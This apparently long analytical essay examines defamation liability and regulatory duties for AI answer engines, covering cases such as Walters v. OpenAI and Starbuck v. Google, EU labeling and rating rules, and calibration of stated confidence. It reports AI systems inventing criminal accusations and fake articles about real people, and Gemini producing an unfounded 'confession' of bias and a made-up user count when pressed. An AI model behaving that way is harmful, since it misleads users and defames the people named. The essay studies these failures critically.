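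No American court appears to have decided whether Section 230 covers answers that an AI system writes, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel called the question unsettled in *Defamation in the AI Era* (February 2026). Google did not raise Section 230 when it moved to dismiss Robby Starbuck's suit, and relied instead on damages, publication and fault. OpenAI's early motion in Mark Walters's suit also relied on other grounds. The companies may not have made the argument in these motions because losing it would set a precedent against them in later cases.

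### A reader who did not believe it

In 2023 the journalist Fred Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group. ChatGPT answered that the radio host Mark Walters, who had nothing to do with the lawsuit, was accused of embezzling the foundation's money. According to Law360's *Amicus Warns Against Immunity, Lays Out Path Forward In ChatGPT Defamation Case*, Walters says ChatGPT then produced the full text of an invented complaint, with the wrong case number.

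OpenAI asked the Georgia court to dismiss Walters's suit. It argued that the output was not defamatory, that giving it to the user was not publication, and that Walters could not show actual malice, according to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*. It also suggested that probabilistic output can never really count as fact, according to Knowing Machines' *Walters v. OpenAI*. Judge Tracie Cason denied the motion in January 2024 without giving reasons. After both sides had gathered evidence, she ruled for OpenAI on 19 May 2025 on three independent grounds: the output did not convey a defamatory meaning, OpenAI was not at fault, and Walters had no damages to recover.

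Cason's first ground was that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have understood the output as stating "actual facts" about Walters. Riehl knew that ChatGPT sometimes invents things and had seen OpenAI's warnings about it. He had also received messages from ChatGPT that it could not open the link he had supplied and that the lawsuit was more recent than its training data. He had a copy of the real complaint, and within about 90 minutes he established that the accusation was false.

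One could read the Walters ruling as being about a well-informed journalist, or as holding that a disclaimer defeats any claim. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (2025), on Eric Goldman's blog, points out that the second reading would end suits over invented statements. Volokh had argued against that result before the ruling, in *Large Libel Models?* (2023). Defamation law does not normally excuse a speaker who repeats an accusation and adds that it may be untrue, and a general notice that software makes mistakes gives readers no particular reason to doubt any one confident sentence. Companies also sell these products as reliable research tools, which makes the notice harder to take at face value.

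The narrow reading seems better, because most of the facts Cason relied on were specific to Riehl. Few people who ask about a courier have a document to check the answer against. A customer who reads that Harrow Freight is unreliable cannot disprove that in 90 minutes, and a warning that the engine "may produce inaccurate information" hardly prepares anyone to distrust a judgment. Other courts may also disagree with Cason, since a trial court's decision does not bind them.

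### Twenty-two outputs and 2,843,917 readers

Robby Starbuck, the activist who blamed Meta's chatbot for his trouble getting insurance, sued Google in Delaware in October 2025. He lists 22 outputs from the preceding ten weeks, most of them from Gemma, one of Google's language models. The outputs linked him to rape, stalking, a shooting and the Capitol riot of January 6, 2021. Starbuck alleges in *Complaint* that the models supported these claims with nonexistent articles, some of which they attributed to real journalists. Google does not contend that the outputs were true. A Delaware judge refused to dismiss the suit on July 24, 2026 (Adams, 2026, *Starbuck v. Google LLC*).

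Google had objected that Starbuck could not say who received the outputs. He had described a woman whose mothers' group looked him up while deciding whether to support his business causes, and a stranger who believed he had joined the riot. He also mentioned his children, his colleagues and 2,843,917 other users. That number came from a Gemini response that "admitted" to spreading falsehoods about him. Google pointed out that Starbuck was asking the court to believe an AI that he accused of constantly making things up.

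Adams accepted the number for now because she was ruling on a motion to dismiss. At this point, a Delaware judge must accept the claimant's factual allegations and draw every reasonable inference in the claimant's favor, and the suit survives if success is conceivable. Federal courts apply a stricter standard, under which the claim must be plausible. Adams found it at least possible that Google's AI tracks its users, had counted correctly and had answered without manipulation by Starbuck. She could then infer that some of those users had received some of the 22 outputs.

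The number is worth almost nothing as evidence. A language model can write a seven-digit figure without having counted anything, and nothing in the ruling indicates that Gemini could read Google's usage records. According to Starbuck's own complaint, more than 400 million people a month used Gemini in 2025, so the figure would mean that Gemini had given a falsehood about him to the equivalent of one in every 140 of them. Google's real records, if it kept any, should come out in discovery, when each side has to hand over evidence.

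Who typed the queries may matter more than how many people typed them. Adams left open whether Starbuck was the only recipient of some outputs. American courts generally don't compensate claimants for statements they solicited themselves, so any outputs he prompted to document the problem may not support his claim. His lawyer acknowledged at the hearing that the two people who had approached him would eventually have to give their names and testify.

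Google also relied on the Walters ruling. Adams distinguished it because Cason had ruled on the evidence, while no evidence yet showed which warnings Google's users had seen. She also noted that Delaware does not require the recipient to have believed the statement, as long as a third party would understand it as defamatory. Riehl's disbelief would therefore have counted for less in her court.

In one of the 22 outputs, on 19 August 2025, Gemma generated a verdict that Starbuck posed an "unacceptable level of risk" to children, given his "confirmed criminal record" and allegations of grooming and sexual assault. Starbuck says that he has no such convictions and that nobody had accused him of these things before. An American court might have protected the verdict on its own as opinion, because how much risk to a child is acceptable is a matter of judgment. But the output included a criminal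 record among the grounds for the verdict, and a court can check whether that record exists. A parent who read the answer would take it as a finding based on convictions.

Google never argued that this output was opinion. It assumed, for its motion, that an AI output can be defamatory, so Adams had no reason to treat the verdict differently from the 21 accusations. If the suit reaches trial, Google could still argue that the output was opinion. It would then have to separate the verdict from the grounds that appeared in the same answer, which looks difficult after *Milkovich*, where the Supreme Court held that an opinion can imply a false fact.

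### Whose knowledge counts?

Starbuck and Google agree, at least for now, that he is a public figure, so he has to prove actual malice, meaning a knowing or reckless falsehood. When the defendant is a company, the claimant must show that the people responsible for the publication had this state of mind. At a newspaper, those people are usually the reporter and the editor. Nobody at Google wrote the sentence about children or read it before it went out. If knowledge requires a person who saw the sentence and knew it was false, no claimant could prove knowledge against a provider for a newly composed answer.

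Walters argued that OpenAI was at fault because it had released ChatGPT knowing that it invents things. Cason rejected this argument for both actual malice and negligence. She reasoned that a publisher is not negligent merely because it knows it can make mistakes, and that a rule to that effect would make OpenAI liable for every error no matter how careful it was. She also found no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known that this particular answer would probably be false. But the comparison with publishers has limits, because a newspaper that knew one of its reporters invented sources, and kept printing his stories unchecked, would have trouble defending the next invention as an honest mistake. OpenAI's best answer was that its expert described its efforts to reduce such errors as industry-leading, and Walters did not rebut him.

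A claimant may be able to prove fault by notifying the provider. Volokh argues in *Large Libel Models?* that a provider can be liable, even under the actual malice standard, if it is told about a specific false statement, does not take reasonable steps to block it, and then repeats it. Quinn Emanuel notes that courts usually assess fault at the moment of publication, so a complaint about a printed article comes too late to show what the newspaper knew when it printed it. But an engine writes a new answer for each user, so a complaint comes before any later answer that repeats the statement.

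Starbuck's lawyers wrote to Google on 31 July and 12 August 2025, before the earliest of his 22 outputs, which is from 14 August. Google objected that the letters had gone to its legal department and that Starbuck had not disclosed their contents. Adams thought it possible that the letters had identified the same falsehoods and reached the employees who police the outputs, and that those employees had then done nothing. She was not convinced that the legal department was separate from those employees, since managing such a system is surely a team effort.

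Volokh's theory covers a false statement that an engine keeps repeating, but the outputs about Starbuck often contained new inventions, with new accusers and articles. A letter written in August could hardly have warned Google about a shooting over a parking space that its AI described on 17 October. Starbuck therefore needs a broader rule, under which a warning that a system invents crimes about a named person gives the provider knowledge of the next invention. A court might accept that, because the provider could respond by making its engine refuse to attribute crimes to that person without a source it has retrieved. No court has yet decided the question on evidence.

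James Keene's suit fits the theory better. Keene, who describes himself as a former FBI operative and whose story became the television series *Black Bird*, says that AI Overviews reported in May 2025 that he was serving life in prison. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), the claim still appeared in June 2026, and false claims about him continued into late September, long after he had complained. The false details seem to belong to the suspected killer whom Keene befriended in prison for the FBI. One Overview answered a question about Keene's wealth by calling him "a criminal, not a celebrity with a known net worth". In September a federal judge in Illinois, Thomas Durkin, let part of the case proceed, and Keene filed an amended complaint on 14 October.

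Starbuck also relies on Gemini's statement that Google had deliberately engineered a bias against him. Adams would not disregard it at this stage, because the model might be able to examine its own design. This evidence seems even weaker than the number of users. A model has no access to executives' motives, and it is likely to produce a confession when a user keeps pressing it about bias. The emails and test results that Starbuck can now request from Google are much better sources of evidence about motive.

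Even a good notice may not be enough, because a provider that tried and failed to fix the problem was probably not reckless, although the subject suffers the same harm as if it had done nothing. In Starbuck's earlier suit against Meta, he alleged that he had warned the company and that its AI went on linking him to the riot. *Defamed by a Llama* (Cheek and Thomas, 2025) reports that Meta's Joel Kaplan apologized publicly and said the company's fix had not "address[ed] the underlying problem". The Supreme Court has shown no wish to relax the standard, and this summer it declined to hear Alan Dershowitz's case against CNN, which he had hoped would overturn it, according to Techdirt's *Actual malice*.

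### Negligence and design

Private claimants, such as a small courier, usually have to prove only negligence. Cason held that this requires evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done, and Walters offered none. According to Eric Goldman's blog, a company as large as OpenAI more or less sets its own industry standard, so it will probably always meet that standard.

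Volokh proposes borrowing from product liability law, where a claimant can show that a design was defective by pointing to a reasonable alternative. His example is a program that checks whether a quotation exists before the system displays it. The claimant would have to show only that the company left out an affordable safeguard, not why the model wrote the false sentence. For an answer engine, the obvious safeguard is to compare each claim with the pages cited for it. The researchers who audited trending queries used a language model to do this, so an expert could tell a jury that the check exists and roughly what it costs.

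A design claim would still miss some errors. Comparing an answer with its source page doesn't catch falsehoods copied accurately from that page, and it tests only the facts behind an evaluation. No accepted test shows whether 41 complaints make a courier unreliable, so a jury would have trouble finding a provider careless for not using one. Notice has the same limitation. From a consumer office letter putting the number of complaints at 4, the provider could know that 41 is false, but a letter saying "we are not unreliable" doesn't identify anything the provider could know to be false.

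### Lost contracts

Walters testified that he had suffered no actual damages. He also had not asked OpenAI for a retraction, which he needed to do before claiming punitive damages. American law sometimes presumes that a defamatory statement caused harm, but on matters of public concern, even a private claimant must prove actual malice to benefit from that presumption. Most private claimants will therefore need evidence of a loss.

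Wolf River Electric, a solar installer in Minnesota, says that Google's AI Overviews reported that the state's attorney general had sued it over deceptive sales practices, and that none of the cited pages contained that claim. In late 2024 its sales staff noticed customers cancelling, and some of those customers said they had read on Google about a settlement with the attorney general, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims*. One customer cancelled a $150,000 contract in March 2025, although the chief executive had told him that the report was false. Volokh considers the company's case considerably stronger than earlier ones because it appears to be a private figure with tangible losses (*Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business*, The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026).

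The amount of the loss will be harder to prove. Wolf River put its damages for 2024 at $24.7 million, and later estimated the total at $110 million to $210 million. If every lost contract were worth $150,000, the 2024 figure alone would require about 165 lost contracts, and more if the court counts only lost profit. Customers don't usually say why they never called, so Wolf River will have to prove most of the sum by comparing sales before and after the Overviews appeared. Google can then attribute the difference to other changes in the solar market.

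Google lost its chance to defend the case in federal court, which large companies often prefer, because it responded too late to the $24.7 million figure. Federal law gave Google 30 days to move the case there once it knew that more than $75,000 was at stake. Wolf River's letter stating the figure arrived with the lawsuit on 14 March 2025, and Google did not act until 9 June. In January 2026 a federal judge sent the case back to the Minnesota state court. No verdict or settlement appears to have followed by early December.

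Starbuck did not describe losing a contract. Google argued that Tennessee law applied, because he lives there, and that it requires proof of damage. Adams did not need to choose between the two states' laws, because Tennessee accepts emotional distress as damage and Starbuck had described his fear that someone who believed the outputs would attack his family. A company can't feel distress, so Harrow Freight would have to prove its losses, as Wolf River must.

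### Cases that end in private

Some suits end before a court answers any of these questions. Starbuck had sought more than $5 million from Meta. They settled in August 2025, and Meta reportedly agreed to hire him as a consultant on political bias in its AI. The other terms are secret. Quinn Emanuel notes that his repeated warnings gave him leverage, but no court ruled on whether they proved fault.

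In *Battle v. Microsoft*, Bing's AI summary combined Jeffery Battle, an aerospace educator, with Jeffrey Battle, a convicted terrorist. The summary introduced the educator and continued, "However, Battle was sentenced to eighteen years in prison". Each part was true of one of the men, but "however" made them read as a single biography. On 23 October 2024 the court sent the dispute to arbitration, a private procedure that usually leaves no public decision. Technology companies routinely put arbitration clauses in their terms of use. A person defamed by an answer engine may well have an account with the provider and so have accepted such a clause, whereas a newspaper can't use one against a stranger it has defamed.

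### Is the output speech at all?

The actual malice rule and the protection of opinion come from the First Amendment, and both assume that the defendant engaged in speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the maker of a chatbot service after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. The company argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbots' output. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway of the federal court in Orlando declined to hold, at that stage, that the output was speech, because the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model should qualify. She allowed the company to invoke its users' right to receive speech. The parties agreed to settle in early 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

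The argument from users' rights seems stronger. A person who asks whether a courier is honest has an interest in the answer even if nobody meant to express it. A provider that feared liability for every harsh answer would make its engine useless for such questions. Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson defended constitutional protection partly on this basis in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023). Volokh still thinks providers can be liable, because human speakers have the same protection and can lose libel suits.

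If courts held that free speech protections do not cover generated answers, a state could treat a false answer like a defective product and hold the provider liable without proof of fault. It could also stop protecting generated opinions, somewhat as the Munich court gave little weight to an opinion that expressed nobody's conviction. Providers have the strongest free speech claim if the answer is their own expression, but the strongest Section 230 claim if it is somebody else's information, so arguing for one could weaken the other.

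A case in Ontario shows how much of the difficulty for American claimants comes from the Constitution. The fiddler Ashley MacIsaac is suing Google there over an Overview that described him as a sex offender, apparently because it had confused him with another man. A First Nation in Nova Scotia cancelled his concert in December 2025 after reading it. Under Canadian common law he has to prove that the words were defamatory, that they referred to him and that someone else received them. The law then presumes that they were false and did harm, and he does not have to prove fault. The Supreme Court of Canada refused to adopt the actual malice rule in 1995, and Canada has no general equivalent of Section 230. Google could try to show that the Overview was true or that it had acted responsibly in reporting on a matter of public interest. An opinion would be easier to defend, because fair comment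 protects opinions that any person could honestly hold on the proven facts. A provider that called Harrow Freight unreliable on the basis of 41 real complaints could meet that test without naming anyone who held that opinion.

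## What do editors and rating agencies answer for?

A lawsuit deals with a judgment after it has done damage. People who judge others for a living also have duties before then, such as checking claims and recording how they reached a verdict. Newspapers and rating agencies developed those duties for texts that someone can read before publication. An answer engine writes while the user waits, which rules out only a few of them.

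### A person to hold responsible

A German newspaper has to print the name of a responsible editor. Under the German states' press laws, this must be someone who can be prosecuted without restriction, which excludes a member of parliament with immunity. The states' media treaty also requires journalistic websites to publish a responsible person's name and address, so anyone they have wronged knows whom to write to. When the Munich publishers' lawyers wrote to Google, they learned that it did not process complaints at the address they had used.

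The responsible editor doesn't need to have read every line. EU media law defines editorial responsibility as "effective control" over the selection and organization of programs or press publications, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). A provider has much the same control over its engine's ranking, filtering and hidden instructions. The definition applies to media services, and an answer engine probably isn't one, but its provider could still name a person who answers for those choices.

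Naming a responsible person would achieve little unless that person could change the system. Newspapers in imperial Germany employed a *Sitzredakteur*, or "sitting editor", a nominal editor whose job was to serve any prison sentences imposed for what the paper printed. An answer engine provider could just as easily name someone who has no control over the system.

### Checking, asking and correcting

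The Editors' Code of Practice, which most British newspapers have agreed to follow, requires them to take care over accuracy and to distinguish clearly between comment, conjecture and fact. The German Press Council's code asks journalists to mark rumors and assumptions as such. Answer engines could do the same. In the EBU's test they mostly did, although few of the questions asked them to judge anyone.

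An editor's checking is harder for answer engines to copy. Software that compares an answer with its cited pages would catch an invented lawsuit. But an editor at the Eastmere Gazette who found "unreliable" in a draft would also ask how many parcels Harrow Freight carries and send the reporter back to find out. A provider could use a second model to check for missing information and search again before the answer appears. That would take time and money, and the second model might overlook the same things.

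Reporters normally ask the subject for comment. German courts expect this of a newspaper that reports an unproven suspicion, and English judges consider it when a publisher claims to have acted in the public interest. The law doesn't generally require it, and in 2011 the European Court of Human Rights refused to make newspapers warn people before writing about their private lives. An engine can't ask for comment on a new answer because it has only a few seconds to respond, and messaging Harrow Freight whenever a customer had doubts about the firm would expose the customer. The engine could look for a statement the firm has already published, but the firm can't have answered an accusation that the engine has just made up.

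Corrections are more promising. The British code calls for a correction "promptly and with due prominence", but a newspaper can't ensure that the people who read the mistake also see the correction. A provider that stores conversations can identify the accounts that received the false answer and could put a notice in each of them. People who searched without logging in would miss the notice.

In Germany, a person or company affected by a factual claim can also demand that the publication carry their own version free of charge, without having to prove the original false. On a website, this reply must stay up as long as the claim does and link directly to it. Harrow Freight could reply to "41 complaints" but not to "unreliable", which is an opinion. Since 1881, French law has given anyone named in a periodical a right of reply, even to an opinion. In 1974, the US Supreme Court struck down a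 Florida right-of-reply law for newspapers in *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* because it interfered with editors' decisions about what to print.

A provider would probably deny that the German rule applies to it, because the rule covers journalistic offerings. If it did apply, a court would have to decide how long an answer "stays up" when it appears on one screen for half a minute. It would make more sense to count the whole period in which the engine keeps generating the claim, and to attach the reply each time it does. The wording would vary, but language models are good at recognizing the same claim in different words.

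### Text that a person has approved

Under Article 50(4) of the EU AI Act, an organization that uses AI to write text and publishes it to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that a machine wrote it. The organization doesn't have to disclose this if either a person has reviewed the text or an editor has had editorial control over it, and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

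The labeling rule has applied since 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that the EU published in July, postponed other parts of the Act but not this one. In Article 50, it replaces only the paragraph on codes of practice, according to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. The law firm Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) also concludes that the substance is unchanged. The Omnibus gave existing systems until 2 December to add machine-readable marks to their output, but that is a separate duty. A company that breaks the labeling rule risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

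Under the Commission's guidelines, which do not bind the courts, review requires someone with relevant knowledge to examine the substance and, at a minimum, check the facts. Spell-checking, automated review and "the mere existence of an editorial policy" don't count. If an AI system changes the substance after the editor has signed off, the exception no longer applies.

A live answer therefore can't qualify, but it usually doesn't need to, because the Commission considers a text published only if a fairly large number of unrelated people can read it. One of its examples of a text outside the rule is a chatbot's news summary that only the user who prompted it can see. One reader is enough for publication in defamation law, so an answer that calls Harrow Freight a scam can count as published when the firm sues but not when a regulator checks for the label. If a thousand customers each get their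 own version, the accusation reaches a large audience even though no single text does. Article 50(1) still requires chatbots to make clear that a machine is answering, unless that is obvious.

Anyone can read Grok's public replies on X, and a post about a campaign group's state funding, like the one in the Hamburg case, plainly concerns a matter of public interest. The operator would have to label such a post, since nobody reviews it before it appears. Google's Overviews are less clear. The Commission counts people who read a text one after another, so an Overview that Google stored and showed to thousands of searchers might well be considered published, though the Commission's examples don't mention this situation.

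An answer could qualify for the exception only if an editor approved it and the engine then showed it word for word. A provider could do this for a few thousand heavily searched names, but not for everyone. If Google showed an Overview on 18% of 5 trillion searches a year, and an editor spent ten minutes on each Overview, Google would need more than 80 million full-time editors.

Even if the labeling duty were followed perfectly, Harrow Freight would learn from the label only that a machine wrote the text, not whom to hold responsible. For text under the exception, the Commission wants the name and contact details of whoever holds editorial responsibility to be easy to find.

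### Agencies answer for their procedure

Credit rating agencies publish opinions on whether borrowers will repay, and the EU has regulated them since 2009. When they rate a member state's debt, they must tell investors and the country the facts and assumptions behind the rating, according to EU Monitor's *Regulation 2009/1060*. They must also publish the rating while the stock exchanges are closed.

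Article 35a, which the EU added in 2013, lets investors and rated issuers claim damages from a rating agency. According to the text on Better Regulation, a legal database, the agency must have broken one of the rules in an annex "intentionally or with gross negligence", and the breach must have affected the rating. The annex covers areas including conflicts of interest, internal organization and disclosure. An issuer must also show that its own misleading information did not cause the breach. *Article 35a Civil liability*, a page of the European Securities and Markets Authority, says that an agency can't exclude this liability and can limit it only in a way that is reasonable, proportionate and allowed by national law. National law also defines "gross negligence". Britain, while it was still a member, treated a breach as intentional if the agency's senior management had acted deliberately.

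An agency that follows the rules and still gets a rating wrong owes nothing under Article 35a. This protects honest mistakes, but it also helps the subject, who has to prove that the agency broke a rule and not that its opinion was false. Under a similar rule for answer engines, Harrow Freight would not have to establish whether "unreliable" is a fact. It would have to show that the provider had, for example, ignored its own method or let an advertiser influence the verdict, and that this had cost the firm money. Finding the evidence would still be hard, since most of it would be in the provider's files. Lawmakers would also first have to write rules for providers to follow.

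### Opinions that no analyst formed

The EU has recently written such rules for environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings, which are more similar to answer engines. These ratings grade companies on matters such as emissions, working conditions and management. Regulation 2024/3005 has applied to them since 2 July 2026, according to Linklaters' *EU ESG Ratings Regulation resources*, and ESMA's *ESG Rating Providers* describes the authority as the providers' direct supervisor. Established firms had until 2 November to apply for authorization. ESMA may not decide on the last of them until spring 2027, so there is little evidence yet of how well the rules work.

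The regulation on EUR-Lex covers both ratings by analysts and scores that come only from "a pre-established statistical or algorithmic system or model". In either case, the company must clearly state that the rating is its own opinion. Because the company that sells the rating must adopt it, the regulation avoids the question of who holds an opinion that no human formed, which troubled English law. A legislature could require answer engines to carry the same statement, but that would not settle whether a court should protect the opinion as free speech.

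The other duties are more demanding. The rating company must use a rigorous and systematic method, review it every year and publish an overview that includes the weight of each factor and any use of AI. It may not sell consulting services to companies or investors, or provide any other service that creates a risk of conflicts of interest. Google sells advertising to firms that its Overviews judge, so a comparable rule would require it to show that it keeps advertising properly separate from the Overviews. An analyst may not influence the rating of a company that employed them within the past year if the job could create a conflict.

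Before publishing a company's first rating, a rating agency must give the company at least two full working days to point out factual errors. The company can also see the main data for free. Newspapers don't owe their subjects this much. If the company never asked for the rating, the agency must prominently tell its clients so and explain whether the company took part. Every verdict from an answer engine is unsolicited, so a provider could add this disclosure automatically.

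For at least five years, rating agencies must also keep records that make it possible "to replicate and fully understand" how they arrived at a rating. Answer engine providers could store the text they produce. An Overview of 300 words takes up about 2 kilobytes, so even if half of Google's 5 trillion annual searches showed one, a year's text would come to about 5 petabytes, which fits on fewer than 200 large hard drives. The retrieved passages would take several times more. Privacy is a stronger objection than volume, because the records would reveal who had asked about whom, but a provider could store the answers apart from the users' identities. The records would then contain what the model received and wrote but not why it chose "unreliable", so they would fall short of "fully understand".

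The regulation counts a score as an ESG rating only if it has an established method and defined rating categories, which leaves a gap for answer engines. If a user asks a chatbot to grade Harrow Freight's treatment of its drivers out of ten, the model will usually give a number without using any method. The number looks like an ESG score but seems to fall outside the rules because it has no method behind it. A provider that wrote down criteria and applied them consistently would come closer to being regulated. The definition also covers ratings of companies and public bodies but not of individuals, so it would not help the Gazette's reporter.

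### Which duties carry over

In the table, "met" means that law or a professional code requires the practice and that it is normal in the trade, though many newspapers fall short of it.

| Duty | Newspaper | Rating agency | Answer engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name someone responsible | Met | Met, in records open to the supervisor | Possible |
| Have a person check the text first | Met | Met for analysts' ratings; for automated scores, people approve the method | Impossible, except for stored answers |
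| Ask the subject first | Met for suspicions | Met: two working days for ESG ratings | Impossible for a new answer |
| Mark a verdict as opinion | Met | Met | Possible |
| Show the sources | In part, since reporters may protect them | Met, as an overview | Met in form, but links often fail to support the text |
| Publish the method | Not required | Met | Possible for scores, hard for single words |
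| Keep advertisers and clients out of the verdict | Met | Met | Possible |
| Keep records | Met for the text | Met for five years | Possible for the text and its inputs, not for the reasons |
| Correct mistakes | Met | Met, by revising the rating | Possible, even for readers who have moved on |
| Carry the subject's reply | Met in Germany and France | Not required | Possible in later answers |

Only two entries in the last column are impossible, and both concern what happens before a new answer appears. Providers can't have a person check each answer about a courier, but before releasing an engine they can have people test how it answers a thousand questions about couriers. A rater does something similar when it approves a method and then lets software apply it. This testing would not catch the one answer that confuses Harrow Freight with a fraudster.

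### How providers describe themselves

Providers describe their role differently depending on what is at stake. In 2012 Google commissioned a paper in which Eugene Volokh and the lawyer Donald Falk compared search results with a newspaper's choice of stories and claimed the same constitutional protection for them. In Munich this year, Google argued that it automatically displayed what other people had written. These positions are compatible, since choosing texts is different from writing them. But neither describes an AI Overview, which Google's system writes.

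OpenAI publishes a Model Spec that sets out how its models should behave. In the 2025 version, the default was an objective point of view. This is close to a newspaper's house rules, although in the Walters case OpenAI also suggested that its model's output could never really count as fact. The Hamburg court noted that Grok's operator called Grok's answers fact-based.

Among answer engine companies, xAI has come closest to admitting editorial control. In May 2025, after Grok inserted remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated replies, the company blamed an unauthorized change to Grok's hidden instructions, the second such incident in three months. It promised to publish the instructions and to stop employees from changing them without review. People and companies that Grok describes can check whether published instructions favor or exclude certain sources. Under the Commission's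 guidelines, the instructions would still be only an editorial policy, because nobody reviews the answers they produce.

### The well-read friend

A well-read friend may be a better comparison for an answer engine than an editor or a rating agency. Someone who asks ChatGPT whether the courier Harrow Freight is honest is doing roughly what people do when they ask such a friend. The friend answers in private, from memory and whatever she looks up, and takes follow-up questions. She doesn't publish her method or call the courier for comment first, and few people would want a law requiring her to. If providers had a rating agency's duties, they might refuse such questions, and users would then know less about a firm that could be a fraud.

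The friend has fewer duties than an agency, but the firm can still sue her for defamation. English common law gives her a defense if she honestly answers someone with a legitimate interest in knowing. In *Macintosh v Dun* (1908), the Privy Council in London, hearing an Australian appeal, refused that defense to an agency that sold reports on traders' credit. It saw no reason to protect people who "trade for profit in the characters of other people". American courts have mostly been more lenient toward credit agencies. Answer engine providers also operate for profit, even when they charge users nothing.

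The difference in scale is a stronger reply. Suppose 10,000 people ask about Harrow Freight, and any adviser has a 10% chance of wrongly calling it a scam. If they ask 10,000 different friends who judge the firm independently, about 1,000 people will hear the accusation, and almost never more than 1,100. If they all ask one engine that gives everyone the same answer, there is a 90% chance that nobody hears it and a 10% chance that all 10,000 do. The average is the same, but a firm can usually survive losing a tenth of its inquiries and may not survive losing all of them.

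Real engines fall between these extremes because their answers vary. A mistake from random word choice spreads like the friends' mistakes, but one from a planted page or from confusing two firms tends to recur across answers. The heavier duties therefore make most sense for verdicts that an engine repeats to many people, which are also the ones an editor could find and review. But any threshold based on the number of readers would favor well-known subjects. A thousand people asking about Harrow Freight would be a tiny number for Google, though they might be most of the firm's new customers that year.

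## How should an answer engine express an evaluation?

When a friend says she is "fairly sure" that a courier is honest, people who know her can tell how much to trust her because they remember how often she has been right before. Users have no such memory of an answer engine's verdicts. For its factual claims, though, researchers can measure calibration, which is how closely the system's confidence matches how often it is right.

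### Measuring calibration

A system is calibrated if, at every level of confidence, the share of its claims that are true matches that confidence. Of 1,000 claims made with 90% confidence, about 900 should be true, and of 1,000 made with 60% confidence, about 600.

Most systems miss this by some margin, and expected calibration error (ECE) puts a number on the margin. Researchers sort the claims into bins by confidence. In each bin they take the gap between the average confidence and the share of claims that were true. They then average the gaps, counting each bin in proportion to the claims in it:

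ECE = Σ (*n* / *N*) × |share true − average confidence|

Here *n* is the number of claims in a bin and *N* is the number in all bins. Suppose an engine makes 1,000 checkable claims about couriers.

| Average confidence | Claims | True claims | Share true | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 500 | 430 | 0.86 | 0.09 |
| 0.80 | 300 | 240 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 200 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

The ECE is 0.5 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.10, or 0.065. This engine is overconfident when it expresses the most or the least confidence, and calibrated in between.

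A low ECE doesn't mean an engine treats every subject fairly. Suppose it gives a confidence of 0.9 to 800 claims about large firms, of which 744 are true, and to 200 claims about small firms, of which 156 are true. Then 900 of the 1,000 claims are true and the ECE is zero, but the claims about small firms are wrong 22% of the time, more than twice the 10% that the stated confidence implies. A provider that wanted to be fair to Harrow Freight would have to measure calibration separately for subjects with few pages about them. An engine can also have a perfect ECE without helping readers tell which claims to doubt, as when it is right 70% of the time and attaches 0.7 to every claim.

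Answers mostly express confidence in words, and people can mean very different odds by the same words. In 1951 an American intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, whose office had produced it, asked his colleagues what odds they had in mind, and they gave answers from 20% to 80%. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band et al., 2024) instead defines calibration by the effect on readers: a text is linguistically calibrated if people who rely on it make calibrated forecasts. Band and colleagues rewarded a small open model when a simulated reader of its text made such forecasts. The model became better calibrated than models tuned only for factual accuracy, and was about as accurate.

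Ordinary models do worse. *MetaFaith* (Liu et al., 2025) found that the hedging in models' answers mostly failed to match how consistently the models answered when asked again, and that simply prompting a model to express its uncertainty helped little. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) found that people overestimate how accurate a model's answers are when they read its usual explanations, and that longer explanations make them more confident even when the answers are no better. Readers' estimates improved when the researchers changed the wording to reflect the model's own confidence, so a provider can do something about the problem.

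### Verdicts have no answer key

To compute any of this, someone has to mark each claim true or false. A phone call is enough to check "the consumer office logged 41 complaints". But no one can mark "Harrow Freight is risky" or "she is biased" this way, because people who agree on every fact may still disagree about whether the word applies. For such claims, "a share *p* is true" and the ECE have no meaning.

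The phrase "probably dubious" is ambiguous. An engine that applies it to Harrow Freight might be 70% sure that the complaints are real, or sure of the complaints but unsure whether they justify the word "dubious". The owner would answer the first doubt with documents and the second with an argument, but he can't tell which one the engine means.

An answer engine can turn some verdicts into forecasts. "Risky" becomes checkable if it means that the firm will lose more than one parcel in 1,000 next year. Credit rating agencies do something similar when they publish how many borrowers in each grade went on to default. An engine can also predict what people would say, for example that 70% of Harrow's customers would call it unreliable. A survey could check that, but it would measure how customers use the word, not whether they are right to use it. Neither method helps much with "biased". To check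 a forecast about a journalist's next 50 articles, someone would still need to decide what fair ones would look like.

### Taking the verdict apart

A better approach is to split the evaluation into its grounds, its standard and its weighting, and to treat each differently. For "Harrow Freight is unreliable", the grounds include the 41 complaints, the standard is the level of complaints at which a courier counts as unreliable, and the weighting is how much a late parcel matters compared with a missing refund or a valid licence. Only the grounds can be true or false, so an answer engine can give a calibrated confidence only for them.

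The engine should first check whether its grounds concern the right person or company. Mix-ups between namesakes led to the Munich publishers' case, the American suit over Jeffery Battle and, apparently, the Canadian one over Ashley MacIsaac. Suppose that the consumer office lists the complaints only under "Harrow" and that a Harrow Removals operates in the next county. The engine estimates a 0.8 chance that the complaints concern Harrow Freight, and a 0.95 chance that they are real and that the Gazette reported their number correctly. If the two are independent, the chance that there are 41 complaints about Harrow Freight is 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76.

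They may well not be independent, since a reporter who is careless about names may be careless about numbers. That hardly matters here, because the chance that both hold must be between 0.75 (0.8 + 0.95 − 1) and 0.8 (the smaller of the two). An evaluation with ten grounds would leave far more room for error.

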